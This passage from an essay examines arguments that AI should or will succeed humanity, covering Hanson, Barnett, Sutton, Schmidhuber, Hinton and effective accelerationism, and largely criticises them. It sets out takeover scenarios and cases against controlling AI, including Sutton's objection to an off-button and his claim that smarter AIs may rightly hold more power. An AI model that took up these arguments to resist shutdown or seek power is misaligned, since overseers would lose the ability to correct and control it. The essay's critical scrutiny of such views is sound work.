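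Some of these disputes depend on the meaning of "human". Torres points out that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use the word for any descendants with at least our moral status, including non-biological ones. By that definition, machines could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. Andrea Sauchelli similarly argues that if some AIs could be "some of us", their survival might mean that we had not gone extinct. A philosopher may have good reasons to define the word this way, but two people who promise to prevent human extinction may then mean very different things.

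### Hanson on descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks we ask more of machines than of our own great-grandchildren. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a 2023 blog post, he argues that our descendants would not share our values even without AI. Human culture is very flexible, he says, and over the last hundred thousand years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, so that our descendants will soon be very different from us. If the change is fast enough, we will still be alive when they arrive, and they will be more powerful than we are.

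Hanson compares this with the scenario many people fear most, in which one AI suddenly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. The AI is made of metal and mathematics while our descendants are made of flesh, but he doubts that this matters much. The AI also changes faster than our descendants would, though he finds such rapid change implausible. And a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people it has overtaken. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes the remaining difference in our attitudes partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

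The comparison is useful because many people talk as if their grandchildren's values were guaranteed. But two kinds of descendant can both differ from us without being equally dangerous. One reader objected under the post that "all humans die" was a rather important difference between the two scenarios. Past generations changed their parents' religion, politics and sexual morals, but mostly did not kill their parents. They had grown up in their parents' care, with bodies and feelings like theirs. Hanson asks how sure we are that human descendants would stay so gentle if culture changed much faster. That is a reasonable question, but it adds a worry about human descendants without giving us a reason to stop worrying about AI.

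Hanson does not argue for killing anyone. He hopes that older minds will be able to retire and live off their investments, though he calls this "far from assured". He has also argued that humans could do well even if AIs seized their freedom, as long as the humans kept their other property. He reasons that AIs would be so easy to copy that their wages would fall to almost nothing, so owning them would not be worth much.

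Hanson also does not make consent a condition. He thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had seen them coming, and he credits progress partly to their ignorance. He worries that voters who can now see what AI will bring may stop it. His argument therefore supports a control succession that most living people would refuse, if it comes about through ordinary social and economic change. In that case, only property law would protect the people displaced, and the new majority could repeal that law.

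### Barnett on unaligned AIs

Shiller's successors are carefully designed to be happy. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, argues that we should not dismiss successors that are not. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he asks what would be lost if AIs that do not share human preferences inherited the future. Utilitarians often treat this as a catastrophe on the scale of an asteroid that wipes out all intelligent life. Barnett replies that AIs, unlike an asteroid, would go on to build a civilisation of their own.

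Barnett argues that if AIs are conscious, their satisfactions count, however odd they are. He imagines a society of paperclip makers who enjoy making paperclips, and sees no great moral difference between their wish for another paperclip and a person's wish for a luxury watch. He expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious whether or not they are aligned. Octopuses and humans probably both have experiences, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm, so consciousness seems to arise fairly easily. Unaligned AIs will also have learned from human writing, so they should pick up many of our ideas about what is valuable.

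Barnett is equally sceptical that humans would fill the universe with happiness, because few people are utilitarians. Most want to leave wild habitats alone, for instance, even where a data centre could support an immense number of happy minds. He concludes that the value of alignment is "plausibly approximately neutral" for a total utilitarian. If AIs turned resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do, utilitarianism might favour creating them even if that caused human extinction.

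The safety researcher Rohin Shah answered in the comments with a toy model in which humanity holds a random thousand of a million possible sets of values, including Shah's own. An AI aligned with humanity would give his values a weight of one in a thousand, while an unaligned AI, drawing its values at random from the whole million, would on average give them a weight of one in a million. Barnett asked whether Shah was equally worried about the next generation of humans, since hardly anyone was a utilitarian five hundred years ago. Shah was somewhat worried, but expected to have far more in common with future people than with unaligned AIs.

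The size of the gap in Shah's model depends on the AI's values being drawn at random. If the AI held a thousand sets of values and took half of them from humanity's thousand, Shah's own values would get one part in two thousand, and alignment would only double their weight. So the disagreement is largely about how much of our outlook an AI absorbs from human writing, which experiments can settle better than moral theory can.

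Another commenter argued for keeping our options open, since an aligned humanity could still hand over to AIs later if that proved to be a good idea. Barnett said this assumed that human values were special, and that waiting is not neutral, because everyone now alive will die of old age in the meantime. His point about waiting is fair, but waiting lets humanity change its mind later, which extinction would rule out whichever values turn out to be best.

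Barnett doesn't want humans to be killed. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he supports work on alignment for their sake. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he proposes a gradual and lawful process of bringing unaligned AIs into the legal system and giving them some control of the future, as we do with children who will not share all our values.

His attitude to risk is harder to reconcile with consent. He suspects that delaying AI would be bad for people now alive unless the chance of extinction is at least one in three, because AI might make them enormously rich and cure ageing. He relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, which implies that gambles that large are worth taking if every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If extra income soon stops mattering much, the model implies great caution, unless AI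 also makes people live longer.

Barnett compares the gamble to driving, which most people accept even though they have more than a 1% chance of dying in a car crash over a lifetime. But drivers choose to take that risk, whereas a developer who went ahead would be choosing a far greater one for eight billion people without asking whether they would accept it in return for wealth and a longer life.

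### The claim that automation is already settled

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AIs can learn to do whole jobs, have since argued that people have little left to decide about the future of AI. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley whatever barriers people put in its way.

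Barnett and colleagues infer that technologies appear soon after they become possible, in an order that nobody chooses. Their main evidence is that different people keep inventing the same things. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed separate papers for the telephone on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found a society that had also developed irrigation, street grids, tax officials and the number zero.

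They also try to explain away the cases in which people rejected a technology. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, so states built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning would take decades to bring any advantage, so a ban that has lasted one generation proves little. AI that can do every job, they argue, would quickly bring enormous benefits, and a country that refused it would fall behind.

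The economic pressure is real, but the history doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, so stopping one seldom stops an invention. Governments acting together may still be able to restrict its use, and most countries have never built a nuclear weapon. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects what he calls total technological determinism and argues that societies can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Even Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay or regulate a technology. Delay and regulation could change much of what matters to the people living through the transition, including whether anyone has learned to align the machines before they take over the work.

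The essay also calls full automation desirable because it could cure diseases, end chronic pain and lengthen billions of lives. These are benefits to humans, so the essay does not argue for experiential succession. It doesn't recommend force or openly argue for control succession either, although humans would find it hard to stay in charge of a society in which machines do all the work. But if the outcome is the same "regardless of what choices we make now", asking people for their consent is pointless, and a company need not wait for it. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, thought that founding the company made sense given its founders' beliefs, but that they were wrong about how hard the problems would be and did not mind outcomes that he minded very much.

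## Richard Sutton's case that succession is inevitable and good

Barnett and his co-founders say that full automation is coming whatever we choose, and they praise it for how it would benefit people. Richard Sutton goes further, arguing that more intelligent beings will inevitably take over from us and that we should be proud of them.

Sutton is probably the most eminent AI researcher to defend succession openly. He teaches computer science at the University of Alberta and invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions bring more of it. This work won him a share of the 2024 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize. He has worked for DeepMind, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces him as a co-founder of a new venture, Oak Lab. Sutton has stated his views on succession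 in talks and interviews for more than a decade, whereas Page's are known only from other people's recollections.

### From consolation to recommendation

In a 2015 talk quoted in Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (*Jacobin*, 2024), Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone. He then asked whether it was so bad that humans are "not the final form of intelligent life in the universe". Sutton was offering consolation for a disaster, and someone could accept it and still do everything possible to prevent the disaster.

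He went further in three talks over six weeks in 2023. The Korean blogger fishpoint reviewed his 26 May talk in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. Sutton traced the fear of AI to human history, in which strong tribes have enslaved or massacred weaker ones, so people now expect machines to do the same to us. He disagreed with their conclusion that we must control AI so that it only ever benefits humans.

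Sutton spoke at a University of Toronto conference on 21 June. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton wanted researchers to consider treating some AIs as citizens rather than tools. He said it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and suggested that they might eventually become our "successors".

On 7 July, Sutton gave a talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession". Lovely quotes two phrases from it, that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The first comes from Moravec's book *Robot*, so Sutton was probably quoting it, but the second is Sutton's own advice. He later told Lovely that biological extinction was "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans". He is hoping for experiential succession, since he expects the machines to be conscious.

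Sutton's tone has varied since then. In September 2025 he told another Shanghai audience that certain organisations and people were exaggerating the fear of AI because they benefited from it, according to China Daily's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He gave his fullest and most careful account that month to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Richard Sutton*. Soon afterwards, *The Wall Street Journal* printed a blunter answer, reproduced by Slashdot. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If we were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". The same essay mentions a post he wrote on X a couple of years earlier, in which he asked why AIs shouldn't be more powerful than people if they became smarter and could be.

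In the abstract for his February 2026 UCLA talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urges people to embrace it with courage and pride.

### The four steps

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
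2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AIs or to humans who have used AI to augment themselves. Patel accepted every step. Sutton called the steps "clear and sure to happen", which is very confident for a four-step argument. If each step had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 66% chance.

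### Whether anyone could stop it

Sutton starts with the lack of a unified authority because a world government could simply forbid superintelligence. Without one, presumably, somebody will build it.

Competition makes this plausible. A company that slowed down alone would risk being overtaken, so even a cautious company would want its government to slow every company down at once. The government would then worry about being overtaken by other countries.

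Suppose one government made its companies wait three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a new generation takes six months to build, each generation would then take about nine. This would delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and companies elsewhere could use the time to catch up.

However, slowing AI development everywhere would require rival companies, and then rival governments, to agree only on slowing down, not on how to run the world. In 1987, governments that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is a harder case, since a country that cheated might gain far more than it could have by breaking the ozone agreement.

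In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, Zvi rejects the idea that humans will never be able to coordinate. Believing that they can't may also help make it true. Labenz's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* opens with the remark that one of the biggest barriers to coordination is people assuming it is impossible and not trying.

Sutton could reply that an agreement would have to hold forever to prevent succession. Suppose a ban on superintelligence has a 5% chance of collapsing in any decade. It then has about a 60% chance of lasting a century, but only about an 8% chance of lasting five centuries. He would probably be right over a long enough period, but inevitability in this sense does not make resistance pointless. On these numbers, everyone alive today could probably live out their lives under the ban, and their descendants would have generations to learn how to build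 safer machines.

Sutton also wants the first step of his argument to stay true. In Singapore in June 2025, he urged people to "resist the calls for centralised control", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He seems to think some kind of central control is possible, since there would otherwise be no reason to resist it.

He opposes it because he fears that central authorities would take too much power and become authoritarian, which is a serious concern. An authority that could stop everyone on Earth from training a powerful AI would need to know what people were doing with large numbers of computers, and it might use that knowledge for other purposes. Sutton prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, but independent governments could cooperate in that way by signing a treaty to slow AI down.

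### Understanding intelligence and going beyond it

Sutton has become more confident about timing. In 2016 he wrote that superintelligence was not imminent but might well arrive within our lifetimes. By August 2022 he was presenting a research plan based on the premise that a genuine understanding of intelligence was imminent. (Both statements are in the list of his talks that fishpoint reproduces.)

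He does not think chatbots will provide that understanding. A large language model first learns by predicting text people have written, and he told Patel that this only mimics beings who understand the world. An animal, by contrast, learns by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. Sutton thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, because language is only a thin layer on top.

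His argument for succession would still hold if he were wrong about this. If language models, with further training, surpassed us at everything while nobody could explain how they did it, researchers would have reached superintelligence without the second step.

There is also little reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned without studying human games, beat AlphaGo, so the best humans had been far from the limit. Much of life lacks Go's fixed rules and clear winner, but it would be a strange coincidence if human brains had reached the limit of what is possible in everything else. These two steps are quite secure as long as nobody stops the research, and whether anyone does depends on the first step.

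### Whether intelligence brings power

Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, which are stronger than we are, and intelligence is surely a large part of the reason. The link between intelligence and power is much weaker among humans. Physicists seldom become presidents, and a brilliant person without money or allies may have no power. Sutton himself points out that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs.

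An AI might also use its intelligence to serve somebody else's goals. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so in his view anything intelligent has goals. One reader of Zvi's post objected that the goals need not be its own, and that "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". Any fortune such a servant made would go to its owner.

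Humans who own a machine economy might not keep it for ever. In an interview that Wilbin posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the speaker recalls that kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. Similarly, a small group of humans might own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, but contribute nothing to it and make none of its decisions. It is unclear whether anyone would go on respecting their property rights, though the speaker adds that this might still happen because keeping humans alive would be very cheap.

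The comparison makes Sutton's fourth step plausible for a society that leaves all its work and decisions to machines. A society could keep some of the decisions, but its companies might then lose business to foreign rivals that had handed over more. Whether people could keep power therefore depends largely on whether governments could agree on limits. Sutton's argument is much less certain than he suggests, because it relies heavily on the claim that governments could not agree.

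Sutton's conclusion is also easier to accept than it first appears, because it covers augmented humans. In a 2022 keynote, he said the goal was to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings (Amii, *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote*, 2022). His forecast would come true if people made themselves far more intelligent and stayed in charge, so it cannot show that AI in particular will take our place.

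### From "will happen" to "is good"

Other people make similar forecasts but find them frightening. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, also starts from four premises. Two are that it will be possible by 2100 to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that competition and coordination failures mean someone will build it. Dung concludes that humanity will permanently lose power, perhaps by going extinct, and presents this as an extreme risk. Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour AIs over humans, and is alarmed by it.

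Sutton distinguishes predicting succession from approving of it. He told Patel that both good and bad outcomes were possible, and Zvi credits him with wanting people to choose carefully between them. He therefore needs separate reasons for thinking succession is worth celebrating.

One of Sutton's reasons is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so creating intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. It would be, but we could understand minds without letting AI succeed us, and understanding them gives us no reason to do so.

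Sutton's next reason is a version of the next-stage argument. He asks people to set aside their human perspective and take the point of view of the universe. He divides its history into four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. He calls plants, animals and humans replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, as parents do when they have a child. But engineers can understand a mind they have designed, so they can change it in new ways and at different speeds. Designed minds could then design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud to have started this.

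The history is roughly right, but coming later is no evidence of being better, an objection that also applies to de Garis's Cosmists. A universe of cold, dead stars would also be a later stage than ours. Sidgwick made the phrase "the point of view of the universe" famous, using it for a moral standpoint from which each individual's good counts equally. Someone who took that standpoint would care a great deal about what happened to eight billion humans.

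We also probably would not understand the new minds. Engineers set up a learning process and train today's AI systems on large amounts of data, rather than designing them as they would a bridge. The AI developer Connor Leahy told Lovely that it is "more like we're poking something in a Petri dish". The problem would remain even if Sutton has a different sort of machine in mind, because the agents he wants to build would keep learning from their own experience throughout their lives. Their makers would understand the rule by which they learned but, much like parents with their children, might know very little about what they had become.

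### Machines as offspring

Sutton compares AIs to children. Moravec claimed that intelligent machines really are our progeny, but Sutton told Patel that we can either call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements or decide that they "are not us" and be horrified. He found it odd that people could feel so strongly about something that seemed to him to be a choice.

If we can choose whether to regard the machines as our children, we need a reason to choose one view over the other. Calling them our children will not make them kinder or happier, and we would normally want to know how they were going to behave before we celebrated. Patel replied that kinship should not reassure us anyway, since the Nazis were human, and we would be very worried about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis.

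Sutton answered that people's attitudes depend on how they feel about change. He thinks the world is in a pretty bad state, so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was doing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change it would be before supporting it, since the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change.

Sutton also compares AIs to children to argue against controlling them. He asked the *Journal*'s writer whether parents would want a button that turned their child off if it did the wrong thing. Almost no parent would, but switching off an AI need not be like killing a child, because its owners could save a copy and restart it later. Parents also have other ways to control their children, and society has police and courts for when they grow up. Those institutions work because no adult can overpower everyone else, but a superintelligence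 might be able to.

Patel suggested a more modest model, in which good parents do not plan their children's careers but do try to make them honest and unwilling to help with anything harmful. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that people can still give their children a good education. Sutton conceded that we might teach general principles, though he expected the children to develop values their parents would find strange.

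### Whether control is wrong

The most distinctive part of Sutton's view is that controlling a superior mind wrongs it. None of the three computer scientists who made the case for succession in the 1990s argued this. According to Rifat, Sutton considers it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asks who would have the authority to choose an AI's goals. People with different aims mostly live together in peace, and he thinks people and AIs could too. He does not want every system to be free from control, and gives self-driving cars as an exception.

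This argument has force if an AI is a moral patient. We think it wrong to own a person however well the owner treats him, and it would be hard to explain why a being with similar feelings and plans should be property. But Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and having that ability does not show that a machine feels anything. Slavery also overrides goals the slave already has, while a designer who gives a new AI the goal of helping people is not yet overriding anyone's goals. Some people still find the idea of a contented servant disturbing, and they may be right, but the analogy with slavery does not show that they are.

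Even if controlling such a being would be wrong, we could decide not to build it, rather than build it and set it free. Yoshua Bengio wants the law to forbid building it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's most advanced AI systems. When Lovely put Page's and Sutton's views to him, Bengio answered that they were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that "this should be criminalized". He said he would ban efforts to build AIs that could overpower us and "have their own self-interest by design".

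In his reply, Bengio treats succession as something people might do to other people, not as an event in the history of the universe. He also answers the charge of slavery, since nobody can enslave a being that does not exist. But a ban on self-interest "by design" would not cover an AI that developed it by accident during training, so other rules would be needed too. Sutton's question of who would enforce a ban around the world also applies to every such ban.

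Sutton told Patel that humans should not feel entitled to a future that always suits them just because they were here first. He thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and that people should concentrate on their own families and local goals. But wanting one's children to live is a local goal, and a company that builds a superintelligence imposes a future on others far more than a family that wants to be left alone.

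In the same interview, Sutton described a danger for future AIs. An AI might send out a copy of itself to learn something, then absorb what the copy had learned, including a virus or a hidden goal. Sutton warned that "you can lose your mind this way", and he expects security against this to become a major concern. The same reasoning would justify humanity in protecting itself from powerful AIs that it does not fully understand.

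### Voluntary change and coexistence

Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary and not "imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because many people would refuse it. Stuart Russell, who also works on AI, mentions in a talk that some people want intelligent machines to take humanity's place on the planet. He disagrees and adds, "we could take a vote on that" (Russell 2024, *AI*).

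Perhaps Sutton means only that nobody should have to augment their own brain or live with machines. That freedom would be worth having, but people would still have no say in who governed them, like villagers allowed to keep their houses after a foreign army has taken over the country.

Sutton's hope for peaceful coexistence has a similar problem. In Toronto, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he wanted to get away from thinking in terms of dominance. Agüera y Arcas may be nearly right if he meant one species deliberately exterminating another. But Lovely notes that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident, and extinction would be no better for us if it were accidental.

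People with different goals can live together partly because they are roughly equal in strength and partly because the law protects the weak from the strong. In his fourth step, Sutton predicts that this equality will disappear. The AIs might still be generous, but humans would then depend on their generosity.

Sutton's question on X, why smarter AIs shouldn't be more powerful, fits worst with the rest of his case. If greater intelligence were enough to justify greater power, there would be no point in steering towards a good outcome, because the most intelligent machine would deserve the future even if it cared only about paperclips. We do not accept this rule among people, since hardly anyone thinks a tyrant should govern because he is brilliant.

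Such a rule would also conflict with what he told the *Journal*, where he accepted human extinction on the condition that we were really holding the universe back. To know whether we were, we would need a standard for what makes a universe better that doesn't depend on who is most intelligent. Sutton said that we are the most interesting part of the universe at present, so perhaps he would judge a universe by how interesting it is. In that case he should want humans to oppose any successor that would make it duller.

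A more charitable reading of the question is that Sutton was objecting to people who want to keep AIs weak no matter what they are like, and was asking for a fair competition. Markets and elections work in roughly this way. But a competition is fair only if someone enforces the rules, including a rule against killing competitors, and Sutton distrusts any authority strong enough to enforce them on a superintelligence. His qualifications seem sincere, but he has not explained what would make the AIs respect them.

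### Schmidhuber and Hinton

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped to develop an important type of neural network in the 1990s, also accepts succession. He has said in talks and interviews that humans are not the crown of creation, and that AIs will spread through the galaxy without us. He is less concerned than Sutton with what we owe the machines. He argues that they will have little reason to fight us, since most of the universe's matter and energy is far from Earth, and he told *The Guardian* in 2017 that they would give us about as much attention as we give ants. But machines could harm us without noticing us, as people harm ants when they build a car park, and the machines' expansion would begin on Earth.

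Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, agrees with much of Sutton's forecast. Sorensen (2023), in *Geoffrey Hinton talks "responsible AI" at a packed Convocation Hall event*, reports on Hinton's talk in Toronto on 27 October 2023, less than four months after "AI Succession". Hinton guessed that digital minds would become much more intelligent than people and take over, partly because they can copy themselves and share what they learn. He said humanity was probably "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. Although he suggested that chatbots might already have subjective experiences, he did not welcome the prospect of a takeover. "That's my best guess," he said, "and I hope I'm wrong."

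Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher in the audience, wondered whether the best AIs might take our side because they found us interesting. She pointed out that she didn't have to be smarter than Hinton to be worth talking to, as long as she knew something he didn't. Hinton advised students to work on AI safety.

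## Effective accelerationism and its argument from thermodynamics

Sutton asked people to take the point of view of the universe, but he never explained how to find out what the universe favours. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, thinks we can learn this from thermodynamics. He is the main founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that since 2022 has called for technology and AI to grow as fast as possible. He argues that physics favours civilisations that capture more and more energy, and that we should help this process along whether or not the beings who continue it are human.

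### From a joke name to a manifesto

Verdon was working on quantum computing at X, Google's secretive research laboratory, when he opened an anonymous Twitter account during the pandemic. In a 2026 interview on the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast, Manifold, he said that he had felt watched, and that limits on what he could say had begun to limit what he thought. He called himself Beff Jezos, after the founder of Amazon, so that people would not connect him with Google.

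Verdon met like-minded people in group audio conversations on Twitter, including one who used the name bayeslord. He recalls in a March 2023 transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), that they bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism. Verdon announced it in May 2022, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several people replied asking what it was.

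The fullest answer came on 10 July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out what they called a physics-first view of the movement. Verdon was about to found Extropic, which designs computer chips intended to run AI on far less energy, and he used his last two weeks of holiday to try philosophy.

Investors soon took up the label. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed Beff Jezos among the patron saints of techno-optimism. In *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, Baker-White (2023) counted several dozen well-known Silicon Valley figures who had begun to align themselves with e/acc. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, called Beff Jezos "brother". Baker-White's article, which *Forbes* published on 1 December 2023, also revealed who Beff Jezos was,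 which few people had known until then, according to Fortune (2023).

### Growth for whom

Andreessen's manifesto is not successionist. He argues that markets and technology drive each other and make people richer, that machines work for us, and that if we slow AI down, people will die whom it could have saved. He wants the human population to grow, and thinks the Earth could easily support 50 billion people. There are still reasons to distrust the manifesto. In *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, a podcast episode from October 2026, Strom-Olsen notes how well its plan for saving the world suits the companies that would profit from it.

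Other supporters hope to change human beings without getting rid of them. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes looking for a reason not to adopt the e/acc label and finding none. It presents e/acc as a return to what the extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, discussed on their mailing lists, including biotechnology, settling space and uploading human minds to computers.

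Verdon goes further in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where he and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that parts of the movement, "e.g. Beff", consider themselves post-humanists. They think consciousness will have to move into non-biological material to reach the stars. They compare insisting on the human form to believing that the sun goes round the Earth, and add that we would not exist if every earlier species had been afraid of evolutionary forks.

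The remark about forks does not fully support their conclusion. When a species forks, the old branch may survive beside the new one, as chimpanzees' ancestors did beside ours. So someone could welcome a new branch of machine minds and still object to losing the human branch.

These groups can work together because each wants governments to leave AI alone. They would disagree if machines began to compete with people for land or power. Having "e/acc" in an online profile therefore does not show whether someone is a successionist.

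### England's inequality

Verdon bases his argument on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who studied why living things copy themselves. Cells often divide, but nobody sees a new cell turn back into the food it was made from. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) derives a relation between how hard a change like cell division is to reverse and how much heat it gives off.

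Suppose a system, such as a dish of bacteria, goes from state I to state II while in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature. England treated the forward change as certain. In the more general form that Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, uses, the relation is:

β⟨Q⟩ + ln[π(II→I)/π(I→II)] + ΔS ≥ 0

- β is 1/kT, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
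- ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat that the system gives off in going from I to II.
- π(I→II) is the probability that a system starting in state I is in state II after a given time.
- π(II→I) is the probability that a system which has reached II is back in I after the same length of time again.
- ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, measured in units of k. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many ways the system's atoms could be arranged while it still looked the same.
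- ln is the natural logarithm.

The relation also holds if an outside force drives the system, provided that the force follows the same pattern forwards and backwards in time.

If the change gives off 10 kT of heat and leaves the system's entropy the same, then 10 + ln[π(II→I)/π(I→II)] must be at least zero. The reversal must therefore be at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, times as likely as the forward change. Equivalently, a change that is about 22,000 times likelier than its reversal must give off at least 10 kT of heat, unless the system's entropy rises.

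England applied this to the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A typical bond in its proteins takes about 600 years to break down by itself, but the bacterium can divide in 20 minutes, so a new cell is extremely unlikely to fall apart into its ingredients in that time. A change this hard to reverse must give off a lot of heat. England estimated that the bacterium gives off less than three times the minimum required, and he thought it remarkable that it wasted so little.

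### What the inequality leaves open

Verdon and bayeslord go much further, writing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into more entropy. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as special cases of this principle. They acknowledge Land when they describe capitalism as a form of intelligence.

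But England's inequality sets a minimum amount of heat for a change that is hard to reverse. It does not determine how likely the change is to happen. In the example above, 10 kT of heat would be compatible with a forward change that has a probability of 90% or of one in a billion.

Giving off more heat does not guarantee that a change will last, either. If the heat rises to 20 kT, the lowest ratio the inequality allows falls to about 1 in 485 million, but the actual ratio can be higher. The inequality would even allow the reversal to be as likely as the forward change.

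Kolchinsky's derivation starts from an exact relation for individual arrangements of atoms, in which the forward probability equals the reverse probability multiplied by e^(Q/kT). A change that gives off more heat is therefore not always more likely, because its probability also depends on that of its reversal. Suppose a system can change in two ways, the first giving off 10 kT and the second 5 kT. If the two reversals were equally likely, the first change would be about 148 times as likely as the second. But if a barrier makes the first change's reversal a million times less likely than the second's, the first change will be about 6,700 times less likely than the second. Similarly, paper in a drawer turns yellow rather than catching fire, although burning would give off much more heat.

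An outside source of energy can sometimes push matter over such barriers. This is the idea behind dissipative adaptation, the part of England's work that Verdon cites most. Matter that happens to absorb energy from the source may get over a barrier, lose the energy as heat and be unable to go back. After many such steps, the matter may look designed to absorb that energy. This could help to explain how some lifelike structures form, but the result depends on the barriers and on the source. More generally, *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems* (2017) explains that the quantities physicists use as shortcuts for predicting a system at equilibrium do not work when a constant supply of energy keeps the system out of equilibrium.

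Kolchinsky accepts the general inequality but disagrees with the many readers who assumed that it limits how fast living things grow and decay. A dead bacterium breaks down into other substances instead of turning back into sugar and oxygen, so its growth and death are separate processes, and no universal law connects the heat of one with the speed of the other. The usual reading also implies that the minimum heat needed for each new copy rises without limit as the population grows, which cannot be right. If the step from heat to growth fails for bacteria, it cannot support a law about companies and galactic civilisations.

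### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it would not follow that we should try to use more. Verdon and bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". One reader replied under their post with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, because it is the will of the universe for her body to return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about what would happen to her body, but that is not a reason to let her die.

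One of Verdon's two replies to this kind of objection is that resistance is futile, because nobody has the power to stop progress. On Manifold he said that things would go where they were going "no matter what". But later in the interview he said that the world is "way more steerable than you think", and that there would have been pretty bad outcomes if nobody had opposed the people worried about AI. If a few people posting on Twitter could change the outcome, other people can too, and they need a reason to push in his direction.

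He also replies that effective altruists try to increase pleasure and reduce suffering, but that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics. In his view, pain is only the body's rough estimate that its survival is in danger. He would prefer to measure survival directly, by how much free energy a civilisation captures and how long it lasts. He uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they control.

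Pain probably did evolve as a warning, but it matters for other reasons too. A drug that stopped years of back pain from a harmless old injury would do the patient good, even though they were in no danger. Physics has no quantity for progress or suffering. Measuring how much energy a civilisation uses doesn't show that using more is better. By Verdon's measure, a society that doubled its energy supply by enslaving half its members would have improved.

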